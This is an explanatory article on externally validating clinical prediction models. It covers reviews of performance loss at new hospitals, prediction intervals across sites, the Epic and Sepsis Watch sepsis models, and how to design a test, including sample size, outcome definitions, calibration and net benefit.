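*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies that used machine learning to predict deterioration in intensive-care patients from their electronic records. Only 84 of the studies (14.7%) externally validated their models at a hospital that had supplied no development data. In the 82 of these where the comparison was possible, AUROC was on average 0.037 lower at the new hospital than in internal validation (95% credible interval 0.027 to 0.052), and it fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of cases.

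The changes were skewed, with a largest loss of 0.391 and a largest gain of 0.140. The mean loss is below 0.05, even though half the losses are above 0.05, because the reviewers chose a statistical model that gives extreme values little weight. A plain average would probably have shown a bigger drop. The reviewers also checked whether models that predict death did better than the rest, since hospitals record death more reliably than sepsis or kidney injury. The difference was close to zero.

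In the largest collection of external tests, *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models* (2021), Wessler, Nelson and colleagues searched for every published test of 1,382 models. They found 2,030 tests, but none for 58% of the models. The median AUROC was 0.77 in the development data and 0.73 in the external tests. Of the tests that reported an AUROC, 81% found a lower value than in development.

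*External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent* (2015) follows 127 newly proposed models through the later literature. Only 32 had been externally validated, 22 of them by an entirely separate group of researchers. The median change in AUROC was −0.05 overall, and −0.04 when some of the original developers took part. The AUROC fell by at least 0.03 for 19 models and never rose by that much.

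*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) compared internal and external results for 86 algorithms that read medical images. External performance was lower for 81% of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the drop was at least 0.05 for 49% of the algorithms and at least 0.10 for 24%. No characteristic of the studies predicted which algorithms would lose the most. The studies used different performance measures, so Yu and colleagues could not calculate a pooled average.

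A hospital that has only the developer's reported AUROC can use the heart registry to make a rough first estimate of how a model will perform at its own site. Wessler and colleagues express each change as a percentage of the original AUROC's distance above 0.5, the level of chance. The median change was −11.1%, and the middle half of the results ran from −32.4% to +2.7%. A model with a reported AUROC of 0.80 is 0.30 above chance. If its AUROC changed as the others did, it would score about 0.77 at the median new site, below about 0.70 at a quarter of sites and above about 0.81 at another quarter.

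The estimate improves if we know how closely the new site resembles the old one. Two clinicians graded each test in the registry on how closely its patients matched the development patients in setting, entry criteria, treatment, era and length of follow-up. The median change was −3.7% for close matches, −9.0% for looser ones and −17.2% for distant ones. The same model with a reported 0.80 would therefore score 0.79, 0.77 or 0.75, respectively. These estimates assume that models starting at 0.80 lose the same share as other models, and that heart models are a fair guide to the model on offer.

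### Why the spread matters more than the average

Even a model with no average loss can perform worse than expected at a particular hospital. Epic's tool for predicting deterioration on the ward almost matched the developer's figure when Patel and colleagues pooled 15 results, but the individual results range from 0.63 to 0.85. The lowest comes from an unusual group, 500 covid-19 patients, but even the seven hospitals in a single study at Yale New Haven range from 0.72 to 0.85.

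The performance changes reported in the reviews vary both because some models lose more performance than others at new sites and because any one model does better at some hospitals than at others. A hospital that has already chosen a model needs to know how much that model's performance varies between hospitals, which requires testing it at many sites.

Lyons and colleagues published such a test in 2023. They studied version 1 of Epic's sepsis model at nine hospitals in one American network, using more than 800,000 encounters. Patel and colleagues obtained the separate results by corresponding with Lyons and colleagues.

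| Hospital | Encounters | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |

Chance explains very little of this variation, because each hospital supplied enough encounters to keep its confidence interval within about 0.02 of the estimate. The model was nearly useless at hospital A and moderately good at hospital C.

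The mean of the nine results is 0.65 and their standard deviation is 0.07. Two different intervals follow from these numbers. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is

mean ± t · s / √k

where s is the standard deviation, k is the number of hospitals and t is 2.306, the multiplier for a standard deviation estimated from nine values. It comes to 0.60 to 0.71. This says how well the nine hospitals pin down the average over hospitals of this kind, and it would shrink towards nothing if Lyons and colleagues had tested hundreds of them.

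A tenth hospital needs the prediction interval, the range that should contain the result at one new site 95% of the time:

mean ± t · s · √(1 + 1/k)

The 1 under the root accounts for the new hospital's departure from the average, and 1/k accounts for the remaining uncertainty about the average. With unrounded values, the calculation is 0.653 ± 2.306 × 0.069 × 1.054, or 0.49 to 0.82. Even after nine large tests, then, the model could be no better than chance at the tenth hospital, or it could be good. The same method gives about a one in four chance that it scores below 0.60 there, and about a one in eleven chance that it reaches 0.76, the bottom of Epic's reported range.

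This calculation is rough because it treats the results as normally distributed and the tenth hospital as a random draw from the same population as the first nine. A hospital outside the network could differ more. Knowing a hospital's sepsis rate may help narrow the range. The two hospitals where 12% of encounters involved sepsis had the two lowest AUROCs. Repeating the calculation without them gives 0.57 to 0.79, which may be a better guide for a hospital with a sepsis rate below 10%. This pattern could be due to chance, since anyone who looks through nine results for a pattern will probably find one, but it has a plausible explanation. According to Michigan Medicine, Lyons and colleagues suggested that sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients.

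Applying the same formula to the deterioration tool's results at seven Yale New Haven hospitals gives a range of 0.68 to 0.91 for an eighth hospital. That is better than the sepsis model's range, but still wide.

Some published prediction intervals reflect differences between models as well as between sites. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) pooled six studies that externally validated models for predicting this blood pressure disorder of pregnancy. Average sensitivity was 0.68, with a prediction interval of 0.25 to 0.94. The studies tested different models, each at the threshold its developers thought best, so the interval describes what to expect from an unspecified preeclampsia model at a new site. A hospital considering one particular model could face a narrower range.

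### When only one or two sites have tested the model

*Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction* (van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2024) covers the 469 models in the heart registry that had at least one usable external test, 1,603 tests in all. About half the models had exactly one. A single test gives no information about how results vary between sites, and standard software then sets that variation to zero, so the resulting interval covers only the sampling error at the site already tested.

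The paper's example is CRUSADE, a model for patients with angina. Its first external validation gave an AUROC of 0.82, with a confidence interval of 0.77 to 0.87. That interval predicted later results poorly. All eight subsequent validations gave an AUROC below 0.82, six were below 0.77, and the lowest was 0.51. The pooled AUROC across all nine validations was 0.69, with a prediction interval of 0.50 to 0.89.

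To deal with this, van Leeuwen and colleagues borrow the missing information from other models. Across the registry, the standard deviation of true AUROC between sites, written τ, averaged 0.055. Someone with one or two tests of a new model can use that value until better evidence arrives. If the tests are so large that sampling error hardly matters, the 95% prediction interval extends

1.96 · τ · √(1 + 1/k)

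either side of the average of k sites:

| Sites tested | Prediction interval for the next site |
|---|---|
| 1 | average ± 0.15 |
| 2 | average ± 0.13 |
| 5 | average ± 0.12 |
| 9 | average ± 0.11 |
| 50 | average ± 0.11 |

Testing a model at a second site noticeably improves predictions of its performance at a new one, but going beyond about five sites adds little, because hospitals differ from their average however precisely that average is known. Further tests are still useful for estimating the model's own τ, which may be well above or below 0.055. It is around 0.07 for the Epic sepsis model, and van Leeuwen and colleagues estimate 0.09 for CRUSADE.

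They checked their approach by predicting the result of each model's next test from its earlier ones. When only one earlier test was available, the standard methods' 95% intervals missed far more than 5% of the next results. Fixing τ at 0.055 brought the share of results inside the intervals close to 95%.

Even when the borrowed τ is combined with the sampling error, the interval for CRUSADE after its first test is about 0.66 to 0.98, which contains only four of the eight later results. CRUSADE's results varied more than those of most models, and its first result was also well above 0.73, the average for heart models. Van Leeuwen and colleagues' preferred method pulls a first result part of the way back towards that average, which slightly improved their predictions when only one test was available. Buyers therefore have reason to be a little suspicious of a single excellent external result,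 even from a sound study.

### Why no model is simply "validated"

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that performance normally varies between sites and that testing can't eliminate this variation. One reason they give is that patients differ even between sites that appear similar. They describe a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, where 26% of patients at oncology centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other centres. The models tested had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95 at the oncology centres and 0.85 to 0.93 at the others.

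People also measure the same variable differently. In another study of ovarian tumours, the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly zero to 20%, depending on which clinician asked. When the researchers surveyed the clinicians, they found that those with high rates had asked more thoroughly, and that the group disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. A model that uses this variable in effect receives a different input from each clinician. Van Calster and colleagues warn that even better measurement can make a model perform worse if it was developed on less carefully measured data.

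A model's performance can also change over time. EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. In a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its average predicted risk was 5.6% at the start, when 4.1% of patients died, and 7.6% at the end, when 2.8% died. Its AUROC showed no steady decline, so a hospital that monitored only AUROC would have missed that predicted risk had risen to nearly three times the actual death rate.

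They conclude that a validation measures a model's performance only in one place and period. They object to declaring a model validated because its AUROC passed 0.7 or 0.8, or because the confidence interval at the new site includes the original figure. The second rule perversely makes it easier for a small study to pass than a large one, because a small study has a wider interval.

Van Calster and colleagues say that good results at tens of varied locations, with recent data and little variation, would be important and reassuring, though no guarantee for the next location. Taken literally, their argument would still rule out calling such a model "validated". The prediction interval measures how much variation remains. For one covid-19 model tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, the interval for AUROC was 0.63 to 0.87, and the interval for observed deaths divided by predicted deaths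 was 0.23 to 1.89. At a new hospital, the model might therefore predict about four times as many deaths as occur, or only about half as many. Van Calster and colleagues say that calibration usually varies more between places than AUROC does, and this model fits that pattern.

They also question whether journals should require an external validation with every new model, because developers could try several sites and report the best result. The heart registry gives some support to this concern. When performance is measured as AUROC above 0.5, tests reported in the same article as the new model scored 9.8 percentage points better than tests by unconnected researchers, after adjusting for how similar the patients were. Selective reporting could explain the gap, but so could developers' better knowledge of how to prepare data for their own model.

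### Models that kept their performance

Some models do well at new sites. In 19% of the tests in the heart registry, the model scored as high as it had in development, or higher. One recent example for sepsis is Sepsis Watch, a neural network that Duke University built with data from patients treated at its hospital in North Carolina in 2014 and 2015. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROCs ranged from 0.906 to 0.960.

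That result is strong given that the model was five years old, the pandemic had begun, and two of the departments had no hospital attached. It also shows that the spread between sites differs from model to model. Even with four results, the prediction interval for a fifth, similar department has a lower bound of about 0.85.

It is harder to say how far the result extends beyond Summa, because all four departments belong to one health system and the test doesn't measure how much performance varies between systems. Researchers at Duke led the test, which included every adult who came to the emergency department and stayed at least an hour. Including all these patients tends to raise the AUROC. Lyons and colleagues tested Epic's model on admitted patients, so it is unfair to compare its AUROC of 0.65 with the 0.92 at Summa.

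It is unclear how much the model's AUROC changed between Duke and Ohio, because the preprint *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, by Valan, Prakash and colleagues, gives three figures for Duke: 0.88 from internal validation, 0.94 on later patients, and 0.83 in its discussion of the results. The AUROC rose in Ohio if the baseline is 0.88 or 0.83, but fell slightly at three of the four departments there if the baseline is 0.94.

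The preprint also has results that the AUROCs conceal. Suppose each department sets its threshold so that 20% of alerts are correct:

| Department | AUROC | Sensitivity when PPV is 20% | PPV when sensitivity is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City | 0.919 | 76% | 23.9% |
| Barberton | 0.906 | 71% | 23.1% |
| Wadsworth (standalone) | 0.928 | 61% | 20.1% |
| Green (standalone) | 0.960 | 27% | 16.3% |

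Green had the highest AUROC of the four departments but caught the smallest share of its sepsis cases, perhaps because sepsis was rarer there. If all four instead choose thresholds that catch 60% of cases, as in the last column, Green's alerts are correct 16% of the time and Akron City's 24%, a difference that staff might tolerate. Under either approach, the alerts worked better in some departments than in others, even though the AUROCs fell in a narrow range.

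### What the published record leaves out

Most models are never tested externally. In intensive care, the share of studies with an external test rose from 7% of those published in 2018 to 24% in 2022. Rockenschaub and colleagues point out that researchers who plan an external test may build more robust models from the start. If so, the average loss of 0.037 is too low an estimate for models that have not been tested externally.

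Many external validations also reuse the same data. Of the 84 intensive-care studies with an external validation, 67 used MIMIC, a public database from a single American hospital, and 49 used eICU, a public database from many American hospitals. At least one of the two appeared in 70 studies, and 36 used only these databases. Researchers choose them because they are free and ready to use, whereas most hospitals are reluctant to share records. The 84 studies therefore contain far fewer than 84 independent new sites, and a hospital in Germany, or a small one anywhere, can learn rather little from them about places like itself. Similarly, Van Leeuwen and colleagues' estimate of τ comes from the same registry that Wessler and colleagues analysed, so the two studies can't count as separate confirmation.

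Unfavourable results may also stay unpublished. *Planned but ever published?* (White, Parsons and colleagues, 2024) followed 928 publicly registered studies of prediction models and estimated that only 27% lead to a publication within ten years. That doesn't prove that bad results are the reason, because some teams were still recruiting patients and others may have run out of money or data. Rockenschaub and colleagues saw no obvious publication bias in intensive care.

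Evidence from cardiology hints that published validations understate the drop. Van Calster and colleagues cite a project that tested 104 heart models together, so the results didn't depend on which tests researchers had chosen to publish. The median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, a drop of 0.12, compared with 0.04 between the registry's medians. Some of the drop was due to the test data, which came from clinical trials, where patients tend to resemble each other. Adjusting for this raised the median to 0.68, which still left a drop of 0.08. The models and datasets differed from the registry's, so the comparison is only suggestive.

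Another bias exaggerates the effect of moving to a new site. In *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, White, Parsons and colleagues (2023) extracted 306,888 AUROC values from the abstracts of medical papers. The values should form a smooth curve if researchers report what they find, but there were too many just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which are common thresholds for a fair, good or excellent model, and too few just below. White and colleagues infer that some researchers reanalyse their data until the AUROC passes a threshold. An inflated AUROC will tend to fall in any fresh test, even on new patients from the same hospital, and they think this explains part of the drop at external validation. The reviews can't be used to estimate how much of the drop it explains, because they compare published figures with external ones without correcting the published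 figures for inflation.

Nearly all of these numbers are AUROCs. In the heart registry, 53% of the external tests reported anything about calibration, and 86% of the models had no external information on it. Rockenschaub and colleagues mention a 2019 competition to predict sepsis, in which the entries' AUROCs fell only mildly at a new hospital. The organisers also scored the entries for usefulness, rewarding alerts from 12 hours before the onset of sepsis to 3 hours after it. On that score, the models did worse at the new hospital than if they had made no predictions.

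## Designing an external test

Researchers make most of the decisions in an external test before they see the first result. This order matters because nearly every decision, from the choice of patients to the treatment of missing data, can raise or lower the score. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps for both regression and machine learning models.

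### Intended use and target population

The tester first writes down who will use the model, on which patients, at what moment and for what decision. Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) argue in *Targeted validation* that testers should name a population and setting in which the model could be used before they start, because otherwise they cannot tell whether the result is relevant. For example, UK Biobank, a large research database, covers only people aged 40 to 69, so testing a model on it does not show how well the model works for people over 69.

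Researchers often do not describe the population in which they intend a model to be used. *Targeted Development and Validation of Clinical Prediction Models in Secondary Care Settings* cites a review in which 23 of 50 studies lacked this description. In one of the studies, a model built in specialist hospitals severely overestimated risk in a general hospital setting, where patients were older and the outcome was rarer.

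A common warning sign is that the tester chose a dataset because it was available, then defined the target population from it. Sperrin and colleagues cite a review of covid-19 models that judged 35 external validations to be at high risk of bias because of the patients or data they used.

### Freezing the model and its threshold

The tester applies the model exactly as its developers specified it. Refitting it to the new data and comparing the coefficients is not external validation, because the refitted model would be scored on the same outcomes it was fitted to. Riley and colleagues advise calculating the predictions with code, never by hand, and plotting their distribution. This is worth doing before looking at any outcomes. If the predicted risks are very different from those in the development study, the cause may be a mistake such as creatinine entered in the wrong units.

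The threshold for action also has to be fixed before the analysis. If a tester tries several thresholds and reports the one with the best sensitivity and PPV, part of the reported performance is due to luck. Riley and colleagues want clinicians and patients to choose the threshold, or a range of them, in advance. An unexplained and oddly precise threshold, such as 0.137, suggests that someone took it from the test results.

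### Choosing the sites

Researchers disagree about which sites make a fair test. Sperrin and colleagues use the example of T-MACS, a model developed in Manchester that estimates the chance of a heart attack in people who come to an emergency department with chest pain. They argue that if only Hospital A in Manchester will use the model, the test should measure performance on Hospital A's patients, and testing elsewhere would add little. If Hospital B in London later wants the same model, it needs a new test. Other researchers have tested T-MACS in Australia and New Zealand, but Sperrin and colleagues consider those results weak evidence for British hospitals.

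On this view, testing a model in a very different place can make it look flawed when it just wasn't built for that place. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that a single lower score can't show whether the model is flawed or the patients are ones it wasn't designed for.

Van Calster and colleagues want tests at many varied locations, because a single test measures performance at only one place and time. Azizmalayeri and colleagues add a reason that applies even to a model that will be used only at the hospital where it was developed. Testing on patients from another hospital shows how the model handles unusual cases, and some unusual cases will eventually appear at the original hospital too.

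They tried this with 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals, using a model that predicts death within 30 days of having a heart valve implanted by catheter. Each hospital in turn served as the external site for a model built at the other four. In four of the five rounds, the predictions were worse at the external site than in internal validation. When the researchers reweighted the external patients to resemble the development patients, the gap shrank or disappeared in three of those four. They conclude that the model can remain suitable for the hospitals that built it even when it performs poorly in an ordinary external test. However, each hospital had only about 45 to 81 deaths, judging by the death rates, so chance may explain some of the differences between hospitals.

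The two sides partly agree. Van Calster and colleagues also recommend a local validation before any hospital adopts a model, and Sperrin and colleagues accept that time always passes between testing a model and using it. They disagree mainly about models meant for a single site, where the answer depends on how much that site is likely to change. Later patients from the same hospital seem to be more direct evidence, since they reflect changes that have actually happened there. For a model sold to hundreds of hospitals, the varied sites are the target population, so the complaint of unfairness no longer applies.

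| Question | Design | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model work where it was built? | Sound internal validation on a large dataset, then later patients from the same site | Future changes at the site |
| Will it work at Hospital B? | A test on Hospital B's patients | Performance at any other hospital |
| Will it work at hospitals of this kind, including untested ones? | Many hospitals from that group | Hospitals outside the group |
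| Where does it fail? | Sites chosen for their different patients, equipment or customs | Whether a low score is the model's fault |

A model that performs badly at a site chosen to be different doesn't always need rebuilding. Sperrin and colleagues warn that requiring a model to work everywhere can make it less accurate in particular places. *From bedside to bench* also calls this tension a dilemma.

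Sometimes Hospital B has no usable records, and the nearest available test comes from Hospital C. Sperrin and colleagues call the difference between the two hospitals a validation gap. They ask testers to describe it and, where possible, adjust for it. Suppose the model detects 90% of heart attacks in younger patients at Hospital C and 70% in older ones. If 80% of Hospital B's heart attacks occur in older patients, the expected sensitivity there is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 70%, or 74%. This assumes the model performs equally well within each age group at both hospitals, which only data from Hospital B could confirm.

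### Leaving out one site at a time

A developer with records from several sites can use internal-external cross-validation to estimate performance at a new one before any outside test. With five hospitals, the developer builds a model on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each hospital has been the test site once. Every round must repeat all the modelling steps. *Generalisable prediction models for outcomes after lumbar spinal stenosis surgery* applied the method to Norway's four health regions and a fifth group of private hospitals. It tuned the settings of its machine learning model afresh in each round so that the left-out group could not influence them.

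A random split is an easier test because every hospital contributes patients to both the development and test data. For example, one model in *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026) includes a separate term for each hospital, which raises or lowers all predictions for that hospital. The researchers could use this term for held-out patients from hospitals in the development data, but not for 626 stays at 20 new hospitals, because estimating a hospital's term requires data from that hospital. A neural network without such a term may learn the same kind of adjustment from traces of a hospital's scanners or coding habits.

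Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, measured how much the choice of cross-validation method affects estimates of a model's performance at a new site. They trained four types of model to recognise heart conditions from 103,438 electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from five sources in China, the United States and Europe. Each source in turn served as the new site. They estimated performance there from the other four sources, once with random folds and once by leaving out whole sources, and compared both estimates with the AUROC at the new site.

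| Model | Average error, random folds | Average error, whole sources left out | Typical size of error, random folds | Typical size of error, whole sources left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | +0.112 | −0.006 | 0.159 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | +0.040 | −0.030 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 | +0.001 | 0.062 | 0.045 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | +0.068 | +0.004 | 0.076 | 0.026 |

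Estimates from random folds were too high for every model. Leaving out whole sources removed most of this bias, and made the transformer's estimate slightly too low. Some pessimism is expected, because each round trains on one source fewer than the final model. But the typical error (the root mean square over the five sources) hardly shrank for two of the models. The residual network's estimate was right on average but still typically missed by 0.14. Some of the bias in the random folds may also come from patients with several recordings, because four of the sources had no patient identifiers and the researchers couldn't keep each person's recordings in the same fold.

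Testing on one left-out region at a time worked well for ISARIC 4C, a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with covid-19. Collins and colleagues show AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.77 when the model's developers did this with eight British regions. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.77 in London, which was not one of the eight. The match is encouraging, though London's hospitals presumably had much in common with those in the rest of Britain.

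With very large datasets, the method is mainly useful for measuring variation in performance. A model with fewer than 100 predictors and more than 100,000 events will barely overfit, so a random split has almost no overfitting to detect (Steyerberg, 2018, *Validation in prediction research*). Variation between practices is more interesting, and a heart failure study described in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* examined it across 225 English general practices with 871,687 patients. *Developing clinical prediction models* mentions an HIV study that rotated through only three countries. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) warns that estimates from so few groups are very uncertain.

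The rotation also never tests the model that will be used on patients. The developer trains that model on data from all the sites, so the results apply to the training procedure, and the final model still needs its own test.

Leaving out a site can't reveal a weakness that all the sites share. If all five hospitals use the same record software, the model may depend on how that software stores a diagnosis and still do well in every round. British researchers can test for this because general practices there use different systems. *Predicting hypotension, syncope, and fracture risk in patients indicated for antihypertensive treatment* describes models built on records from practices that use Vision software and tested on records from practices that use a rival, EMIS. *Full BLOOD count TRends for colorectal cAnCer deteCtion (BLOODTRACC)* reports a test of the same design for models that detect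 bowel cancer. Its test data exclude practices that had switched from Vision to EMIS, since these might have supplied records for both development and testing. All the practices still belong to one country's health system, so if a model depends on British habits of ordering blood tests, only a test abroad is likely to reveal it.

### Fixing the outcome and the timing

Before extracting any data, the tester decides which records count as the outcome, when the model makes its prediction, and how long afterwards to look for the event. The sepsis studies showed that changing the definition alone can move a model's AUROC by almost 0.1.

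Riley and colleagues recommend questions from PROBAST, a tool for judging the risk of bias in studies of prediction models. One question is whether all the inputs are available when the model is used. A model that doctors run before an operation to predict death in the following 28 days can't use anything recorded during the operation. Another question is whether the outcome definition includes any of the inputs. If low blood pressure is part of the definition of shock, a model that uses it to predict shock is partly predicting its own input.

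The people who decide which patients had the outcome should not know the model's inputs or its score. A doctor who knows that the model rated a patient as high risk may be more likely to diagnose the outcome in a doubtful case, and that diagnosis then counts as a correct prediction. Readers can compare the published outcome definition with the one in the study's protocol. If the two differ and the report gives no reason, someone may have changed the definition after seeing the results.

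### How many patients

Steyerberg cites a leukaemia study as an example of a test that was too small. The researchers used 44 of their 54 patients to build a model that predicts relapse, then tested it on the other 10. The three who relapsed were exactly the patients in the model's high-risk group, so the result was perfect.

A test with three patients who relapse and seven who don't has only 21 pairs to compare. Steyerberg simulated 100,000 tests of this size for models whose true AUROC was 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, and did the same for larger samples. The table gives the range that contained 95% of the results.

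| True AUROC | 3 events in 10 patients | 100 events in 333 patients | 500 events in 1,667 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.29 to 1.00 | 0.64 to 0.76 | 0.67 to 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.43 to 1.00 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.78 to 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 to 1.00 | 0.86 to 0.93 | 0.88 to 0.92 |

In tests on ten patients, a mediocre model with a true AUROC of 0.7 got a perfect score 6% of the time and did worse than chance 15% of the time. A model with a true AUROC of 0.9 got a perfect score 35% of the time. The leukaemia result could therefore have come from anything between a mediocre model and an excellent one.

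Steyerberg also describes MammaPrint, a 70-gene test for breast cancer. Its first publication used 78 women to develop the test and 19 to validate it, and women classed as high-risk had 18 times the risk of the others. The ratio was 5.1 in a later study of 295 women and 2.4 in a trial of 6,693.

For years the usual advice on sample size was a rule of thumb. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) tested six published models on repeated samples from a large dataset and concluded that a validation needs at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. In the simulation, 100 events give an AUROC within about 0.05 of the true value.

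Riley and colleagues object that the rule ignores the model and the setting, since precision also depends on how widely the predicted risks are spread. They replace it with a set of calculations in which the tester decides how narrow the confidence interval for each measure must be, then supplies the expected frequency of the outcome, the expected AUROC and the distribution of predicted risks. The development study is usually the best source for these three inputs.

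The simplest calculation concerns the ratio of observed to expected events, O/E, which is 1 if the model is right on average. If a share φ of patients have the outcome, the standard error of ln(O/E) in a sample of n patients is about √((1 − φ)/(nφ)). Solving for n gives

n = (1 − φ) / (φ · SE²)

Riley and colleagues apply their method to a new test of ISARIC 4C, in which they expect 43% of patients to deteriorate. They want a 95% confidence interval for O/E that is 0.22 wide, which corresponds to a standard error of 0.056. That takes 0.57 / (0.43 × 0.056²), or 423 patients. The other measures have their own formulas:

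| Measure | Width of 95% interval | Patients needed | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.1 | 347 | 149 |
| Net benefit at a 30% threshold | 0.2 | 407 | 175 |
| O/E | 0.22 | 423 | 182 |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 | 408 |

The test needs 949 patients, the largest of the calculated sample sizes. The rule of 100 events would have required only 233. In simulations with 233 patients, the observed frequency at a given predicted risk varied by 0.20 to 0.25 between samples over most of the range, even though the model was perfectly calibrated. With 949 patients, it varied by 0.05 to 0.15. Narrowing the interval for the slope to 0.2 would take 2,137 patients and improve the curves only slightly, which Riley and colleagues think is hard to justify.

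A fixed number of events can also be far too low when the outcome is rare. If the outcome affects 5% of patients, the formula above gives a sample size of about 6,060 patients, with 303 events, to estimate O/E with the same relative precision.

All these numbers depend on guesses about the new site. If its patients are more alike than expected, the test needs more patients, so Riley and colleagues suggest trying several assumptions or running a pilot study. A tester who already has a dataset of fixed size can reverse the calculation to find out how precise the results will be before paying for access.

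### Missing inputs

Some patients' routine records lack a blood test or a weight. The test should handle these gaps the same way the model will in use. If the developers have specified a method, such as filling in an average value, the tester should primarily assess that method. Riley and colleagues say that most developers don't specify one, in which case the tester may have to try several plausible methods and report the results of each.

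Dropping incomplete records changes the population. Doctors tend to order more tests for patients who worry them, so patients with complete records may be sicker than the rest. If the tested group is much smaller than the eligible group, that is a reason to check who is missing. Filling in missing values from other data can also make the test misleading if it uses information clinicians would not have at the time of the prediction, such as the outcome or a measurement from the next day. Azizmalayeri and colleagues fitted their method for filling gaps on the development patients alone, so data from the test hospital did not influence it.

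A tester who will have to exclude incomplete records needs a larger sample. In the ISARIC 4C example, Riley and colleagues need 949 patients with complete records, so they would recruit 999 if they expected 5% to have missing data.

### Choosing the measures

A test needs to measure discrimination, calibration and usefulness for the decision, because a model can pass on one and fail on another. Riley and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. They built it on 2,188 patients from one part of a large trial and tested it on the other 38,642. The AUROC was 0.81, and O/E was 1.01, so the model predicted almost exactly the right number of deaths. But the calibration slope was 0.72. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, because predicted risks differ more between patients than actual risks do on the log-odds scale. Here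 the model overestimated risks above 20%.

The usual calibration plot, which divides patients into ten equal groups by predicted risk, would have hidden most of this error. Nine of the groups had predicted risks below 20% and the tenth averaged about 40%, so the plot would have had no points above that. Riley and colleagues ask for a smooth curve fitted to the individual patients' data, with a confidence interval.

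The error may not matter much in practice, since doctors will probably treat a patient with a 40% risk of death in the same way as one with a 60% risk. Net benefit measures this practical side. It counts the true positives and subtracts the false ones, weighted by how much harm a false alarm does relative to the benefit of catching a case:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × p/(1 − p)) / n

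Here p is the predicted risk at which clinicians act. Acting at 10% implies that they would accept nine false alarms to catch one case, so each false alarm subtracts a ninth of the benefit of catching a case. In the hypothetical group of 1,000 patients from the first section, the alert caught 80 cases of sepsis and raised 90 false alarms. If it went off at a predicted risk of 10%, its net benefit would be (80 − 90/9)/1,000, or 0.07. Treating all 1,000 patients would give a net benefit of (100 − 900/9)/1,000, or zero.

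Comparing a model's net benefit with that of treating everyone can show that the model isn't worth using. Riley and colleagues' second example is a model that predicts the return of breast cancer within five years. It has a positive net benefit at every threshold up to 79%, but below 38% it does no better than treating everyone. If doctors and patients would choose treatment at a 20% risk, the model adds nothing to their decision.

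### Reporting every site separately

A test at ten hospitals should produce ten sets of results, with a confidence interval for each. The tester can then combine them in a random-effects meta-analysis and give a prediction interval for the model's performance at the next hospital. Pooling all the patients to calculate a single AUROC hides the variation between hospitals and can make a useless model look good.

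Suppose two hospitals of equal size have sepsis rates of 20% and 2%, and a model gives every patient at the first hospital the same high score and every patient at the second the same low one. Within each hospital the AUROC is 0.5, so the model can't help nurses at either one tell which patients have sepsis. But the first hospital has 91% of the sepsis cases and only 45% of the patients without sepsis, so the AUROC for the combined data is 0.73.

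If 949 patients come from ten hospitals, the test can estimate average calibration well but provides little information about any one hospital. A tester who wants a precise estimate for each hospital has to apply the sample size calculation to each one. Riley and colleagues also want results for subgroups such as sex and ethnic group, which requires still more patients. The TRIPOD+AI guideline provides a checklist for reporting such a test.

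### Who should run the test, and with what access

Collins and colleagues prefer that independent investigators carry out external validations. Developers have less reason to publish a poor result, and there were also hints of this bias in the heart registry. But outsiders have little reason to do the work, because journals show little interest in external validations, particularly when the findings are unexciting.

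The developers can help an independent tester prepare the inputs, because they know how the inputs should look. It would be safest for that help to end before anyone compares the scores with the outcomes.

The tester needs the complete model. For a regression, this means every coefficient and the baseline risk. Many models that predict survival over time use Cox regression, and if the developers don't publish the baseline survival probability, nobody else can calculate a patient's risk. Machine learning models often exist only as software or on a developer's server. Software that runs inside the hospital is easier to test because patient records don't have to leave the hospital. In either case, the tester should record the model's version and save every score with its time, because a log of alerts alone is not enough to calculate an AUROC or draw a calibration curve.

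The tester would normally need the development data to judge how closely the new patients resemble the old ones, but hospitals are reluctant to share it. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest sharing an autoencoder instead. This is a neural network trained to compress and reconstruct the development patients' records. It reconstructs unfamiliar patients' records badly, so the tester can use the size of its error to measure how unusual a new patient is without seeing the original records.

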